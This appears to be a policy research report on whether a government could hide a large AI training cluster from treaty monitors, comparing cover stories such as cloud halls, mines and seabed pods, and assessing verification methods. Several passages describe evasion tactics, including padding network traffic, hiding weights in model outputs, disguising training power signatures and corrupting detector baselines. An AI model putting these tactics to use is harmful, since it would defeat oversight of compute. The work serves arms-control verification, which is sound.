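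Their judgement looks right for the construction period. A conversion can happen mostly indoors, and large buildings often have industrial cooling anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The survey did not cover factories, but a big plant with a few towers would not be unusual.

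The argument is much weaker once the site is running. Few people would question a warehouse that received crates of equipment, but a warehouse doesn't use 150 megawatts. If the owner claims the power is for making aluminium or steel, a monitor can check whether the site produces any. Teague and colleagues' "ordinary" building therefore has to be either a very large working plant, whose normal consumption hides the cluster's, or a factory whose product is too light to track.

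Among plants with light products, a chip factory is the most troublesome cover. A large one can draw more than 100 megawatts around the clock, has heavy cooling and backup power, and operates in secrecy. Its wafers would fit in a few lorries, so a material balance would reveal almost nothing. But the owner would have to explain where the chipmaking machines were, and few companies make the most advanced ones. Monitors of an AI agreement would also already be watching chip factories. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include inspections of them.

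There are few enough aluminium smelters to check one by one. The United States has four left, and the world has roughly 200. Analysts could measure each smelter's halls from above, compare their size with the site's power supply, and save inspections for sites where smelting could not account for a large amount of the electricity.

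## Could it pass as an ordinary cloud data centre?

From outside, a commercial cloud data centre is the hardest of the three covers to see through. It has a legitimate reason to own nearly everything that would look suspicious elsewhere, including a large power line, chillers, generators and regular deliveries of servers. If it serves AI customers, it can also have AI chips and the back-end network that connects them. Its output is harder to check too, because it leaves as encrypted data through a few optical fibres, whereas inspectors can weigh a smelter's metal and count the bitcoin that a cryptocurrency mine earns.

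The owner declares the building and lies only about its use. They might declare a hall of AI chips as ordinary servers. They might admit to having AI chips but say the chips run finished models for users (inference) when they are training a new one. Or they might say that hundreds of customers share a hall that one secret project occupies. The table gives a judgement of how well each claim would withstand scrutiny.

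| False claim | What should still differ | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers, not AI chips | Floor space, liquid cooling, orders for chips and transceivers | Sometimes a satellite analyst; any inspector in the hall |
| Inference, not training | Links between groups of racks, traffic to users, rhythm of power use | An inspector with instruments |
| Many customers, not one | Contracts, traffic, how much of the hall works in step | Someone with the firm's records or a meter on its power supply |

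### Ordinary servers instead of AI chips

AI racks draw far more power than ordinary ones. NVIDIA plans for 1.2 megawatts for eight GB200 racks, or 150 kilowatts each, while a rack of ordinary servers commonly draws around 10. The 107 to 125 megawatts that our site has for computing would run 710 to 830 of the AI racks, or 11,000 to 12,500 ordinary ones. At about 2.5 square metres a rack, including aisles, the ordinary servers would need around 30,000 square metres of floor, and the AI racks about 2,000. An analyst can measure a roof from above, so a small building with a very large power supply would contradict the owner's claim that it is an ordinary cloud data centre.

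An owner could get round this by putting the AI racks in a building sized for ordinary servers and leaving most of the floor empty. Older air-cooled AI servers would fill more of the floor. Amazon's AI chips already run in standard halls with no obvious fans outside, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

The mixed sites of 2025 and 2026 have made AI data centres even harder to identify by appearance. Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, combines weatherproof tents, rented space in other companies' buildings and Meta's traditional halls, according to Epoch AI's notes quoted by 404 Media. Epoch AI had to combine land-use maps, gas turbine permits and pictures of cooling equipment to estimate its size. A hall that looks like an ordinary cloud data centre may now hold AI chips even if nobody intended to disguise them.

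Purchases are better evidence, because ordinary servers don't need AI chips or hundreds of thousands of optical transceivers. But a cloud firm with twenty sites can say the chips went to the other nineteen, and to check this a monitor would have to count the chips at all of them. Inspectors who could enter the suspect hall could identify AI servers within a few minutes, because they look very different from ordinary ones. This disguise is therefore the least useful of the three to a state that has agreed to inspections.

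### Inference instead of training

If the owner declares the site as a cloud data centre and admits that it holds AI chips, the chip orders, cooling and rack density all fit that declaration. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) notes that the industry serves users on the same H100-class chips that it buys for training. The same companies also do both kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training.

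If no full network connected the racks, that could clear the owner of hiding AI training. A full network wouldn't prove that the owner was hiding it, since cloud firms often install one anyway. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks could serve a trillion-parameter model, whereas its example of training such a model connects 8,000 racks. An owner who only wanted to serve users could therefore run our site's 710 to 830 racks as more than a hundred separate groups.

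External network traffic is a weaker clue. Cankaya's estimate of 600 gigabits a second for 200,000 chips serving users would scale to 150 to 180 gigabits a second at our site. An intelligence service tapping the cable could notice if the real figure were a hundredth of that. But the owner could pad the line with meaningless encrypted data, which costs almost nothing. The owner could also serve real users with half the chips and train with the rest. Traffic depends so heavily on model size and answer length that a monitor could not expect to notice that it had been halved.

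### Many customers instead of one

A hall of AI chips with dozens of little-known tenants is quite normal. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100 equivalents. The median estimates in Epoch's Chip Users explorer show the five leading developers using about 6 million at the end of 2025, which leaves more than two-thirds for everyone else.

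The leading developers often rent their computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Plans also change before a building opens. *AI datacenters*, a public list of large sites, reports that OpenAI and Oracle abandoned six planned buildings at Abilene, Texas, and that Microsoft arranged to lease them, with 700 megawatts of capacity. A monitor relying on the original announcement would have named the wrong user.

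A single customer using all of our site's roughly 130,000 H100e would have more compute than OpenAI's total at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 103,000 H100e. A hundred customers with about 1,300 each could not do what that one customer could.

A site training one model should look different on a power meter from an ordinary cloud data centre. Chips training one model raise and lower their power use together, while the swings from separate cloud jobs come at different times and partly cancel. If a hundred equal jobs ran independently, their combined swing would be about a tenth as large as that of one job using the whole site. Smoothing equipment would hide much of this difference, though.

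A real cloud provider's accounts should also show many contracts and payments, and its support staff should deal with many clients. A state could fake the paperwork by having twenty companies it controls each rent part of the hall, and then run one job across all the parts. A monitor would have to ask whether a shipping line or provincial bank on the customer list had any use for 2,500 or more AI chips.

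### What outsiders can establish today

Public trackers are much better at finding AI data centres than at learning who uses them, and even their coverage is easy to misread. According to Epoch AI's announcement, the 13 large American sites it was tracking held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents of AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025, or about 15%. The other 85% or so lay outside its database. TechSpot mistakenly reported that the 15% was held by a "hidden subset" of obscure sites.

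Coverage has since risen to 46%, but Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, to focus on buildings designed for AI. This excludes many of the older cloud halls that an owner could quietly refit with AI chips.

For many of the sites it covers, Epoch AI estimates the power and assumes that the chips are those the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. This is sensible for an honest company, but it can't reveal a hall whose contents differ from what the company usually installs. Epoch AI adds that even a perfect analysis sometimes can't show who uses a site, or how much of it they use, because rental deals are often secret.

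Company totals have the same gap. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. The difference of 1.5 million H100e equals nearly twelve sites like ours, even though Google files public accounts.

Colocation sites, where a landlord supplies space, electricity and cooling and tenants bring their own servers, are harder still to monitor. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that these sites account for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and that landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. They are worried about neighbouring tenants spying on each other, but the same secrecy would help hide an undeclared training project.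 In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify who was training AI models on their servers, as banks verify their customers. Shah and Feldman describe the proposal as effectively dead.

Operators could still be a useful source when they answer to a different government from the one under suspicion. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government could order those companies to report what they host. That would not help if a government put a secret project in a domestic data centre run by its own cloud firm, which is the more likely choice.

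### Fingerprinting, recomputing and limiting data

If inspectors cannot tell from outside what a data centre is computing, they have to check the computing itself. Most proposals start with the data that enters and leaves.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of each batch of data, which is a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all and cannot be used to reconstruct the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the owner would have to store the data. Months later, the inspectors could choose a hash at random and ask for the data behind it. If the owner had altered that data, its hash would not match the one the inspectors held.

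The device would also have to stop the owner from smuggling data out inside ordinary traffic. It would overwrite the free fields in each packet's header with random numbers that both sides helped generate, and release packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carried as little information as possible. Simple optical splitters would give each side a copy of the signals from the other side's equipment, so neither would need to trust the other's chips.

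This would show what crossed the boundary, but not what the chips did inside it. A secret training run could still finish, and the owner would then have to get the model out. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cheat could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's answers. At that rate, 200,000 chips serving users at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, or a one-terabyte model in under three days. At our site, with 51,000 to 60,000 chips, a two-terabyte model would take about two and a half weeks. These are worst cases, and chips busy serving users can't be training, but an owner could train first and leak the model later.

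Recomputing random samples would make this much harder. Inspectors would rerun recorded requests on the declared model and compare the answers. Until recently, small differences were normal because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the sums. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that owners could use such differences as an excuse, or to hide extra computing. According to Cankaya and colleagues, recent work shows that many inference systems already reproduce their outputs exactly if the hardware, software and batch size are the same, so an owner who logged those settings would have no excuse for a mismatch.

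The sample can be small. If one answer in a thousand did not come from the declared model, recomputing 5,000 random answers would expose at least one false answer 99% of the time. This would show that the declared work was genuine, but not whether chips that finished early had spent the remaining hours on something else, so inspectors would also need to account for the chips' time.

A cap on the speed of links between groups of chips, such as the one Scher and Thiergart suggest, makes training across the groups so slow that the owner gains little from it, provided no single group is large enough to train a dangerous model alone. The cap reveals nothing about the jobs the chips are running.

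### Instruments that listen for training

Electrical sensors could help account for how the chips are used over time, and two studies from autumn 2026 tested how well the sensors would work against an owner trying to hide that use.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter at the edge of a site. Their software tracks the drifting rhythm of training steps with a method borrowed from sonar. When the owner made no effort to hide, it caught at least 96% of training runs that replaced declared inference, with a 1% false alarm rate. Each test lasted five minutes, so a meter running all day at that setting would raise about three false alarms.

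They then tried eight ways of hiding training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, and it concealed up to 73% of the five-minute periods. With a full day of readings and a much stricter alarm setting, the software still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, varying the work this much also meant that training an equally good model took 93% to 267% more computing. If that held at our site, a run of three and a half days would take seven to thirteen days, which would give the monitor more time but might not deter a government.

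The data was simulated, and most of the tests had nothing between the chips and the meter to smooth the power. The main training run also made up 90% of the AI load. The signal would be weaker if the operator installed battery racks, as some owners already do, or gave only a third of the hall to the secret run and the rest to real customers. Other loads with a regular cycle can also trigger the alarm.

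A sensor on each chip would be harder to fool. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He trained a detector only on permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference jobs, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 55,000 chips would produce more than 6,000 false alarms an hour, although one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Inspectors would need to fit probes to only a sample of chips, or combine readings before acting on them.

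The detector's weak point is its recordings of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the owner's chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and showed no sign of a fault.

### How ready the checks are

A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, can also sign a statement of what code it ran. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as a near-term option for inference and estimates that cloud firms could comply within two to three years. But it found that neither Google's nor Amazon's main services for running AI models offered this feature to customers. A rival government would also have to trust the chipmaker, which makes these statements less useful between states than within one.

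| Check | What existed in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing all traffic | A design, and a software simulation at 39 megabits a second | No hardware; one typical outside link carries 100 gigabits a second |
| Recomputing samples | Exact reproduction under recorded settings | No place to do it that both sides trust |
| Capping bandwidth | A test by Sarbakysh and Moskvin on four chips | Untested at the scale of a hall |
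| Metering a site's power | Simulations | No trial at a real multi-chip site |
| Sensing a chip's current | A trial on one chip | False alarms, and recordings an owner can corrupt |
| Signed statements from chips | Single-chip versions on sale | No support for jobs across many chips as of April, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) |

None of this is ready to check a hall of 50,000 chips against a hostile government. Money is not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration of their device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the field is small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of just over 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can verify facts about AI systems. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, allows one to two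 years to develop the technology, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

The most complete design, Cankaya's June 2026 working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines network taps with recomputed samples and guards around the building. He wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which at our site would be $300 million and $30 million. He also warns that a mismatch might come from cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. Better equipment would not solve this problem, so both sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

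### The conflict with trade secrets

Recomputing an answer requires the model, its code and the customer's request, and an AI company would not want a rival government to have any of these. The owner will fear that computers supplied by the inspectors for the check leak this information, while the inspectors will fear that computers supplied by the owner give false results.

Cankaya proposes that both sides bring computers, run the same check on each and compare the results in a sealed facility that discloses only what the parties have agreed. Nobody has shown that such a facility would satisfy two hostile governments. If it leaked a thousand bits a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years to leak, but a two-page description of a better training method would take less than a minute. Customers' medical records or military questions could leak nearly as fast. Exempting military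 halls would remove some of these objections, but it would also give a party that wanted to cheat an obvious place to train.

Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid the conflict by letting an owner prove mathematically that an answer came from the declared model without revealing the model. They take far more computing than the original work, but inspectors would need them only for samples. Cankaya has since written that he underestimated how soon they could be practical, and that his June design is already out of date as a result.

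### The cost of waiting

An agreement could keep suspect halls switched off until the tools exist. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American AI data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, a wait of one to two years would cost about $750 million to $1.5 billion for our site. Idling a finished hall might cost more than opening one late, because its chips would lose value in the meantime.

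Idling data centres would be very expensive across the industry, and honest owners would bear the cost along with cheats. OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and idling that much capacity for a year would cost nearly $10 billion at Carnegie's rate. It would also shut down a service with around a billion users, though an agreement might allow inference, which took up roughly half of OpenAI's computing.

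A cheaper interim rule would let the halls run only after owners had removed the back-end network and capped the remaining links. Inspectors could check most of this by visual inspection, without seeing any customer's data. Cloud firms would lose their training business in those halls, and inspectors would have to keep returning at short notice because owners could easily reverse the changes.

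## Would building underground or underwater avoid the need for a disguise?

Burying a cluster or sinking it in the sea hides the machines from satellites but not their connections to the outside world, so the owner still needs a cover story. A 150-megawatt site inside a mountain needs a power line, somewhere to put its heat, and staff who come to work every day. If the cavern is new, the owner also has to explain a large amount of excavated rock.

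Governments have invented such stories before. Between 1968 and 1972, East Germany's secret police built a bunker near Leipzig and disguised the ground above it as a water company's holiday camp. That story would explain a fence, some bungalows and a few cars, but not the use of 150 megawatts of power.

### What stays above ground

The most likely covers for a large hole in the ground are a mine, a military base and a road or railway tunnel. The table shows our judgement of how well each would explain what our 150-megawatt cluster needs.

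| What a monitor might notice | Mine | Military base | Civil tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power line for 150 MW | Plausible only at one of the largest mines | Hard to explain | No; a boring machine needs perhaps 10 MW, and only while it digs |
| Thousands of lorryloads of rock | Yes | Yes, if the state admits to building bunkers | Yes, but the tunnel's length sets the amount |
| Large flows of warm air or water | Partly, because mines pump out both | Hard to explain | No |
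| Technicians on every shift for years | Yes | Yes | Only during construction |
| Inspectors turned away at the gate | No | Yes | No |

Monitors can check a mine much as they would check a smelter. If digging, hoisting and grinding take about 50 kilowatt-hours per tonne of ore, a mine that drew 150 megawatts all year would process 26 million tonnes. Its waste heap would grow month by month, and trains or a conveyor would carry the product away. A military base has no product to weigh, and its owner has an accepted reason to keep inspectors out, so it is probably the strongest of these covers.

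Teague and colleagues suggest that an underground site could use off-grid power, which would remove the need for a power line. But a gas plant running at 40% efficiency burns 375 megawatts of fuel to make 150 megawatts of electricity, and releases the other 225 megawatts as heat in its exhaust and cooling water. An owner who put the plant in the mountain with the chips would have to remove two and a half times as much heat as the chips alone produce, and would also need a gas pipeline. A nearby hydroelectric station avoids both problems, so mountains with dams deserve more of a monitor's attention than mountains without them.

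### Getting the heat out of a mountain

Rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb what the site produces. If the tunnel walls stayed 20°C warmer than the surrounding rock, each square metre would absorb only about 5 watts after a year, so our site would need around 30 square kilometres of wall.

Air can carry the heat away, but it takes a lot of air. Warming a cubic metre by 10°C takes about 12 kilojoules, so removing 100 megawatts at that temperature rise requires about 8,300 cubic metres a second. Even at 10 metres a second, a strong wind, that flow needs about 830 square metres of intake openings and about the same area for exhaust. With tunnel entrances 15 metres high and 15 metres wide, 100 megawatts would need about four for intake and four for exhaust, and our 150-megawatt site about six for each. Most mines ventilate with far less air.

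Water can carry away the same heat through a pipe. A cubic metre of water warmed by 10°C carries about 42 megajoules, so removing 100 megawatts takes only 2.4 cubic metres a second. At 2 metres a second, that flow would fit in a pipe about 1.2 metres across. Our whole site would need 3.6 cubic metres a second, or about 310,000 cubic metres a day.

A buried cluster is therefore best built beside the sea, a deep lake or a large river. Elsewhere it would need cooling towers or dry coolers on the surface, which a monitor could spot as easily as at any other site. An intake pipe on the bottom of a fjord is hard to find, but the warm water has to be discharged somewhere. In a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second, the heat from our site would raise the temperature downstream by about 0.4°C. A monitor could look for this difference with thermometers upstream and downstream of a suspect mine,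 if the host government allowed access to the river.

Groundwater is a poorer substitute. Iron Mountain's data centre in a Pennsylvania mine uses a 35-acre aquifer for cooling, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers are ugly. Why not bury them all?* If the aquifer were 10 metres deep, our site would heat it by about 2°C a day. The aquifer might be enough for a short training run but not for a year.

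### The data centres already underground

Lefdal Mine Datacenter, on the west coast of Norway, shows how little of a large site has to be visible. It occupies a former olivine mine whose halls lie 700 metres inside a mountain and 60 metres below sea level. *Data mining* (2025), published by the trade publication DCD, reports that the mine has 120,000 square metres and that one finished level, 300 metres long, has room for 80 megawatts of computing. Twelve heat exchangers on that level, with a combined capacity of 90 megawatts, pass the heat to fjord water, which comes in at 8°C according to Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*. The site has no evaporative cooling towers. The company's chief commercial officer told DCD that no local resident had complained about the site in the eight years since it opened, because "we're hidden".

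According to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*, Lefdal also put its newest transformers in separate halls deep in the rock to protect them from intruders and drones. An analyst would therefore learn very little here from two of the features that Epoch AI looks for, a substation and rows of cooling units. The analyst could still find the connection to the regional 132-kilovolt network and the construction traffic. The owners advertise the site, so they aren't trying to hide it from governments.

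Even so, outsiders can easily misjudge Lefdal's size. DCD wrote that customers were using 80 megawatts. 3i Infrastructure, which agreed to pay about €300 million for a majority stake, reports 37 megawatts in operation and another 43 under construction. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) estimates that a surface site elsewhere in Norway runs 51,000 H100e on 42 megawatts of IT power. At that rate, Lefdal's 37 megawatts could support about 45,000 H100e and the full 80 about 97,000, though nothing suggests that its customers have filled it with AI chips. The one AI system DCD describes there has 304 chips.

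Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, built part of its Gui'an Qixing data centre in Guizhou province underground. The site has more than 30,000 square metres of tunnels inside a hill 100 metres high, with five entrances each about 15 metres tall, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*. But most of the site is on the surface. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) gives the total area as 470,000 square metres and says that only a sixth of its 300,000 servers would be in the tunnels. At 400 watts each, those 50,000 servers would draw about 20 megawatts, an eighth of our site's load. Baxtel's *Tencent*, a directory entry, lists overheads for the whole site of about 10% of the computing load, which suggests that the cooling is efficient but doesn't show how it works.

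If Tencent's 30,000 square metres are spread over two floors inside a space 15 metres high, the volume is roughly 225,000 cubic metres; if they are all ground area, it is twice that. Tencent dug out somewhat less, because DCD's *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* says that the company combined new tunnels with natural caves. Our site would need a similar amount of digging. Lefdal's standard halls are 12 metres high and hold 10 to 15 megawatts each, so 150 megawatts would need ten to fifteen of them. If each covers about 800 square metres, the halls, roads and plant rooms might take up 200,000 cubic metres. That is 540,000 tonnes of rock, or 27,000 loads for a 20-tonne lorry. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock, so the heap would cover about three hectares to a depth of 10 metres and would be visible in free satellite images.

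An owner who starts with an old mine avoids nearly all of this. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, says that most underground projects occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters, and that going underground is expensive. Capacity Media reports that Lefdal spends only 40–50% of what an above-ground building would cost. Both can be right, because Lefdal uses a mine that had already been dug.

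Sharing a mine that still produces ore would also explain the lorries and night shifts. Chapman's *Can a 5MW data centre thrive in a mine* describes Trentino DataMine, which is building a data centre in a working mine in the Italian Dolomites. A mine's ordinary electricity use could hide that data centre's 5 megawatts, but not our site's 150.

### More countries have a reason to dig

A buried data centre stands out less than it used to, because drone attacks give operators a reason to build underground. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Russia's Ministry of Digital Development recommended putting especially important data centres underground or in bunkers. Ukrainian drones had damaged one at Sasovo earlier that month. The Russian government also wants to disguise such sites, according to Cawley's *Russia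 wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is considering underground data centres because of the conflict in its region, according to AiF's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

If many states bury or camouflage lawful data centres to protect them from air attack, finding a hidden one is much weaker evidence that its owner is cheating. An agreement could allow burial but require owners to declare the site to the other parties first, so that undeclared digging would be suspicious. But a state at war might refuse to give its enemy's allies a list of targets.

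### The "military city" near Beijing

The best-known suspicion about a buried AI project concerns a construction site about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. On 30 January 2025 the Financial Times published a report based on satellite images of the site, which covers roughly 1,500 acres and has deep pits. Major work had begun there in mid-2024. The newspaper cited current and former American officials who believed that the Chinese military was building a wartime command centre at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. Rennie Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, counted at least 100 cranes over five square kilometres. According to UNN's *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing*, he saw signs of several possible underground facilities, possibly joined by passages, and said that a fuller assessment needed more data. (UNN gives the site's area as 60 hectares,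 which is smaller than the five square kilometres over which he counted cranes.) Asia Times says that guards turned the newspaper's reporters away.

Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank, doubted that the site was a bunker. Hsu thought it was so much larger than a normal base that it was more likely an administrative complex or a training centre. Asia Times points out that the army already has a headquarters 100 metres underground in the hills west of Beijing.

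Nothing in these accounts of the report concerns AI. Commentators suggested that link, notably Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. His *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that the base's purpose would justify heavy security, that it has room for an enormous data centre, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could both cool the machines and partly mask their heat. Webster also says his own non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

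The argument shows that the site would be a good hiding place, but so would any large, guarded military base. Digging, guards and official silence are about equally likely whether or not the base contains a cluster, so they are almost no evidence that it does. A supply of hundreds of megawatts would be much better evidence, as would chips that went missing on their way to Beijing.

The lake might help a monitor more than it would help the army. Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 megawatts released into calm fresh water could warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm top layer doesn't mix with the water below. In winter, when Beijing's lakes usually freeze, the same heat could melt nearly 40,000 tonnes of ice a day, leaving a patch of open water that would be visible in an ordinary photograph.

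### A cluster on the seabed

Cooling is easier underwater than inside a mountain. Underwater data centres are sealed steel capsules, often called pods, that release their heat into the surrounding water and connect to shore by a power and data cable. Microsoft sank two test pods. The larger one, with 864 servers drawing 240 kilowatts, spent two years off Orkney in Scotland from 2018. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024.

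Teague and colleagues found only one company, China's Highlander, running underwater data centres commercially. Its pods off Hainan sit 35 metres down and hold several hundred servers each. Its newer site near Shanghai is only partly submerged and draws power from an offshore wind farm. That site was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and should reach 24 when complete. Teague and colleagues also ask whether a state could run a training cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed, which would take 150 to 200 megawatts, or 65 to 87 times what the Shanghai site was using.

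They find no obstacle in the electricity supply, because undersea cables already carry gigawatts. They assume 2-megawatt pods, more than anyone has verifiably run underwater, so the cluster would need 75 to 100 of them. Spaced 15 to 30 metres apart, the pods would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares. The field would be 130 to 300 metres across, which is too wide for the short optical links that their study describes, but the longer-range fibre that Cisco now uses would reach.

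Repairs are the main difficulty. A run of this size might stop every half hour, and nobody can reseat a connector inside a sealed pod on the seabed. MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers* notes that maintenance may mean lifting the whole module to the surface. Subsea Cloud, an American company, says it could retrieve one of its pods in 4 to 16 hours, but Teague and colleagues could not verify that or confirm that the company operates any. Microsoft's low failure rate is weak evidence here, because its servers had no AI chips, and sealing out damp air does little for optical links. A government could install many spare links and chips and leave the broken ones in place. Teague and colleagues think this could work for an owner who cared about secrecy above everything else, though it would cause severe delays.

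### Would anyone find it?

The heat from a running underwater cluster would probably not give it away. Teague and colleagues took 0.3°C as the largest warming that would stay within the sea's natural variation. They estimate that a 200-megawatt cluster would stay below that if the current is faster than about 0.17 metres a second, and most open coastal water moves faster. Satellites have followed the warm plume of a South Korean nuclear station for 100 kilometres, but a plant of that size, 5,900 megawatts, sheds perhaps 60 to 80 times as much heat as the cluster would, and releases it at the surface. Thermal satellites could still help detect clusters in shallow, calm places such as coves and lakes, where building in secret would also be easiest.

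Lefdal would be an easy place to test this because its fjord is fairly sheltered. If the same formula held there, its 37 megawatts would warm the surface by about 0.2 to 0.6°C, which is about the limit of what a satellite could detect. The warming would be smaller if the outlet is deep. The owners could supply the true load for comparison.

Sound travels further. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, which is 100 or 120 hertz, and steel pods pass some of the hum into the water. Teague and colleagues estimate the whole cluster's source level at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale. By a simple formula, a listener could detect that from 3 to 60 kilometres away, but they use 5 to 20 kilometres as a working figure because shallow water absorbs more sound than the formula allows for.

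Territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so the microphones would usually have to be inside them. The American network built to hear submarines relies on a deep layer of ocean that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, so it would be of little use for detecting a cluster 35 metres down. A buoy dropped from an aircraft could listen for up to eight hours, if the aircraft could reach the area. The estimate also assumes that the cluster receives alternating current. The high-capacity cables Teague and colleagues cite to show that supplying power is feasible carry direct current, and the equipment that converts it would sound different.

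Hearing the hum would probably not be enough to identify the cluster, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations all hum at the same frequency. A single offshore wind turbine produces about 156 decibels, more than the upper estimate for the whole cluster, though not all at that frequency. To identify pods, a monitor would probably need an underwater drone with sonar, which could cover nine hectares in a few passes. An alert host could hear the drone coming, so Teague and colleagues would have the agreement include the right to conduct such surveys or to place permanent microphones on the seabed. A state that refused would attract suspicion.

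Building underwater would be far more conspicuous than building on land. About 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cable, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cable a cluster would need. These ships carry radio transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can pick out a ship with its transponder off. The pods are pressure vessels, which 20 to 30 shipyards could probably build, and an order for 75 or more would stand out. After construction, a ship would have to return to the same spot each time a pod needed lifting.

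A cable that a state laid before the agreement took effect would escape all this. A cable laid for a wind farm might too, because the farm needs the same ships and produces the same hum, as the Shanghai site shows on a small scale. A monitor would have to compare the electricity the farm should have produced with what reached the shore. If the turbines averaged 40% of full output, a cluster drawing 150 megawatts around the clock would use all the power from a 375-megawatt farm and need a supply from land on calm days. The monitor would find that hard to overlook if it could get the grid's accounts.

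### Is the seabed the hardest place to hide?

Teague and colleagues rank an ordinary industrial building as the easiest of the three routes, an underground site as harder, and the seabed as the hardest. They have good reasons for putting the seabed last, because a seabed site requires rare ships to build and technicians can't walk into it every day as they can with a mine.

The order of the other two, an industrial building and a cavern on a military base, is less certain because it depends on when the monitor starts looking and where it may enter. An industrial building is easy to put up, but an inspector can walk through it in an afternoon. A cavern on a military base is harder to build, especially if it must be excavated, but much easier to keep inspectors out of. Digging also gives a rival time to notice. Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and the United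 States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, more than two years before it began enriching. That plant used a small fraction of the power our cluster would need.

Building underground or underwater doesn't change how the owner got the machines, and satellite images of a finished site might show only a power line and a tunnel entrance. Scher and Thiergart's case for tracking chips is therefore strongest for these sites.

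## How small must a cluster be before a disguise is plausible?

Every cover so far has had to account for about 150 megawatts. A state could hide a smaller cluster much more easily, since a site that draws 5 megawatts wouldn't have to pass as a smelter or bitcoin mine. How small the cluster could be depends on how much computing the forbidden model takes, and that amount is falling.

### From operations to megawatts

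In a large training run, an H100 might average 35% of its peak speed, or 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Over 100 days, one chip would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 33,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, midway between Scher and Thiergart's estimate and that of Teague and colleagues, the chips would draw 46 megawatts, not counting cooling.

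The table repeats the calculation for other chips, using the watts per H100e implied by Epoch AI's site estimates. Cooling and other overheads would add 20–40%.

| Main chip | Watts per H100e | 10^25 operations (3,300 H100e) | 10^26 operations (33,000 H100e) | 10^27 operations (330,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,400 | 4.6 MW | 46 MW | 460 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2,100 | 6.9 MW | 69 MW | 690 MW |
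| Nvidia B300 | 880 | 2.9 MW | 29 MW | 290 MW |
| Google TPU v7 | 720 | 2.4 MW | 24 MW | 240 MW |

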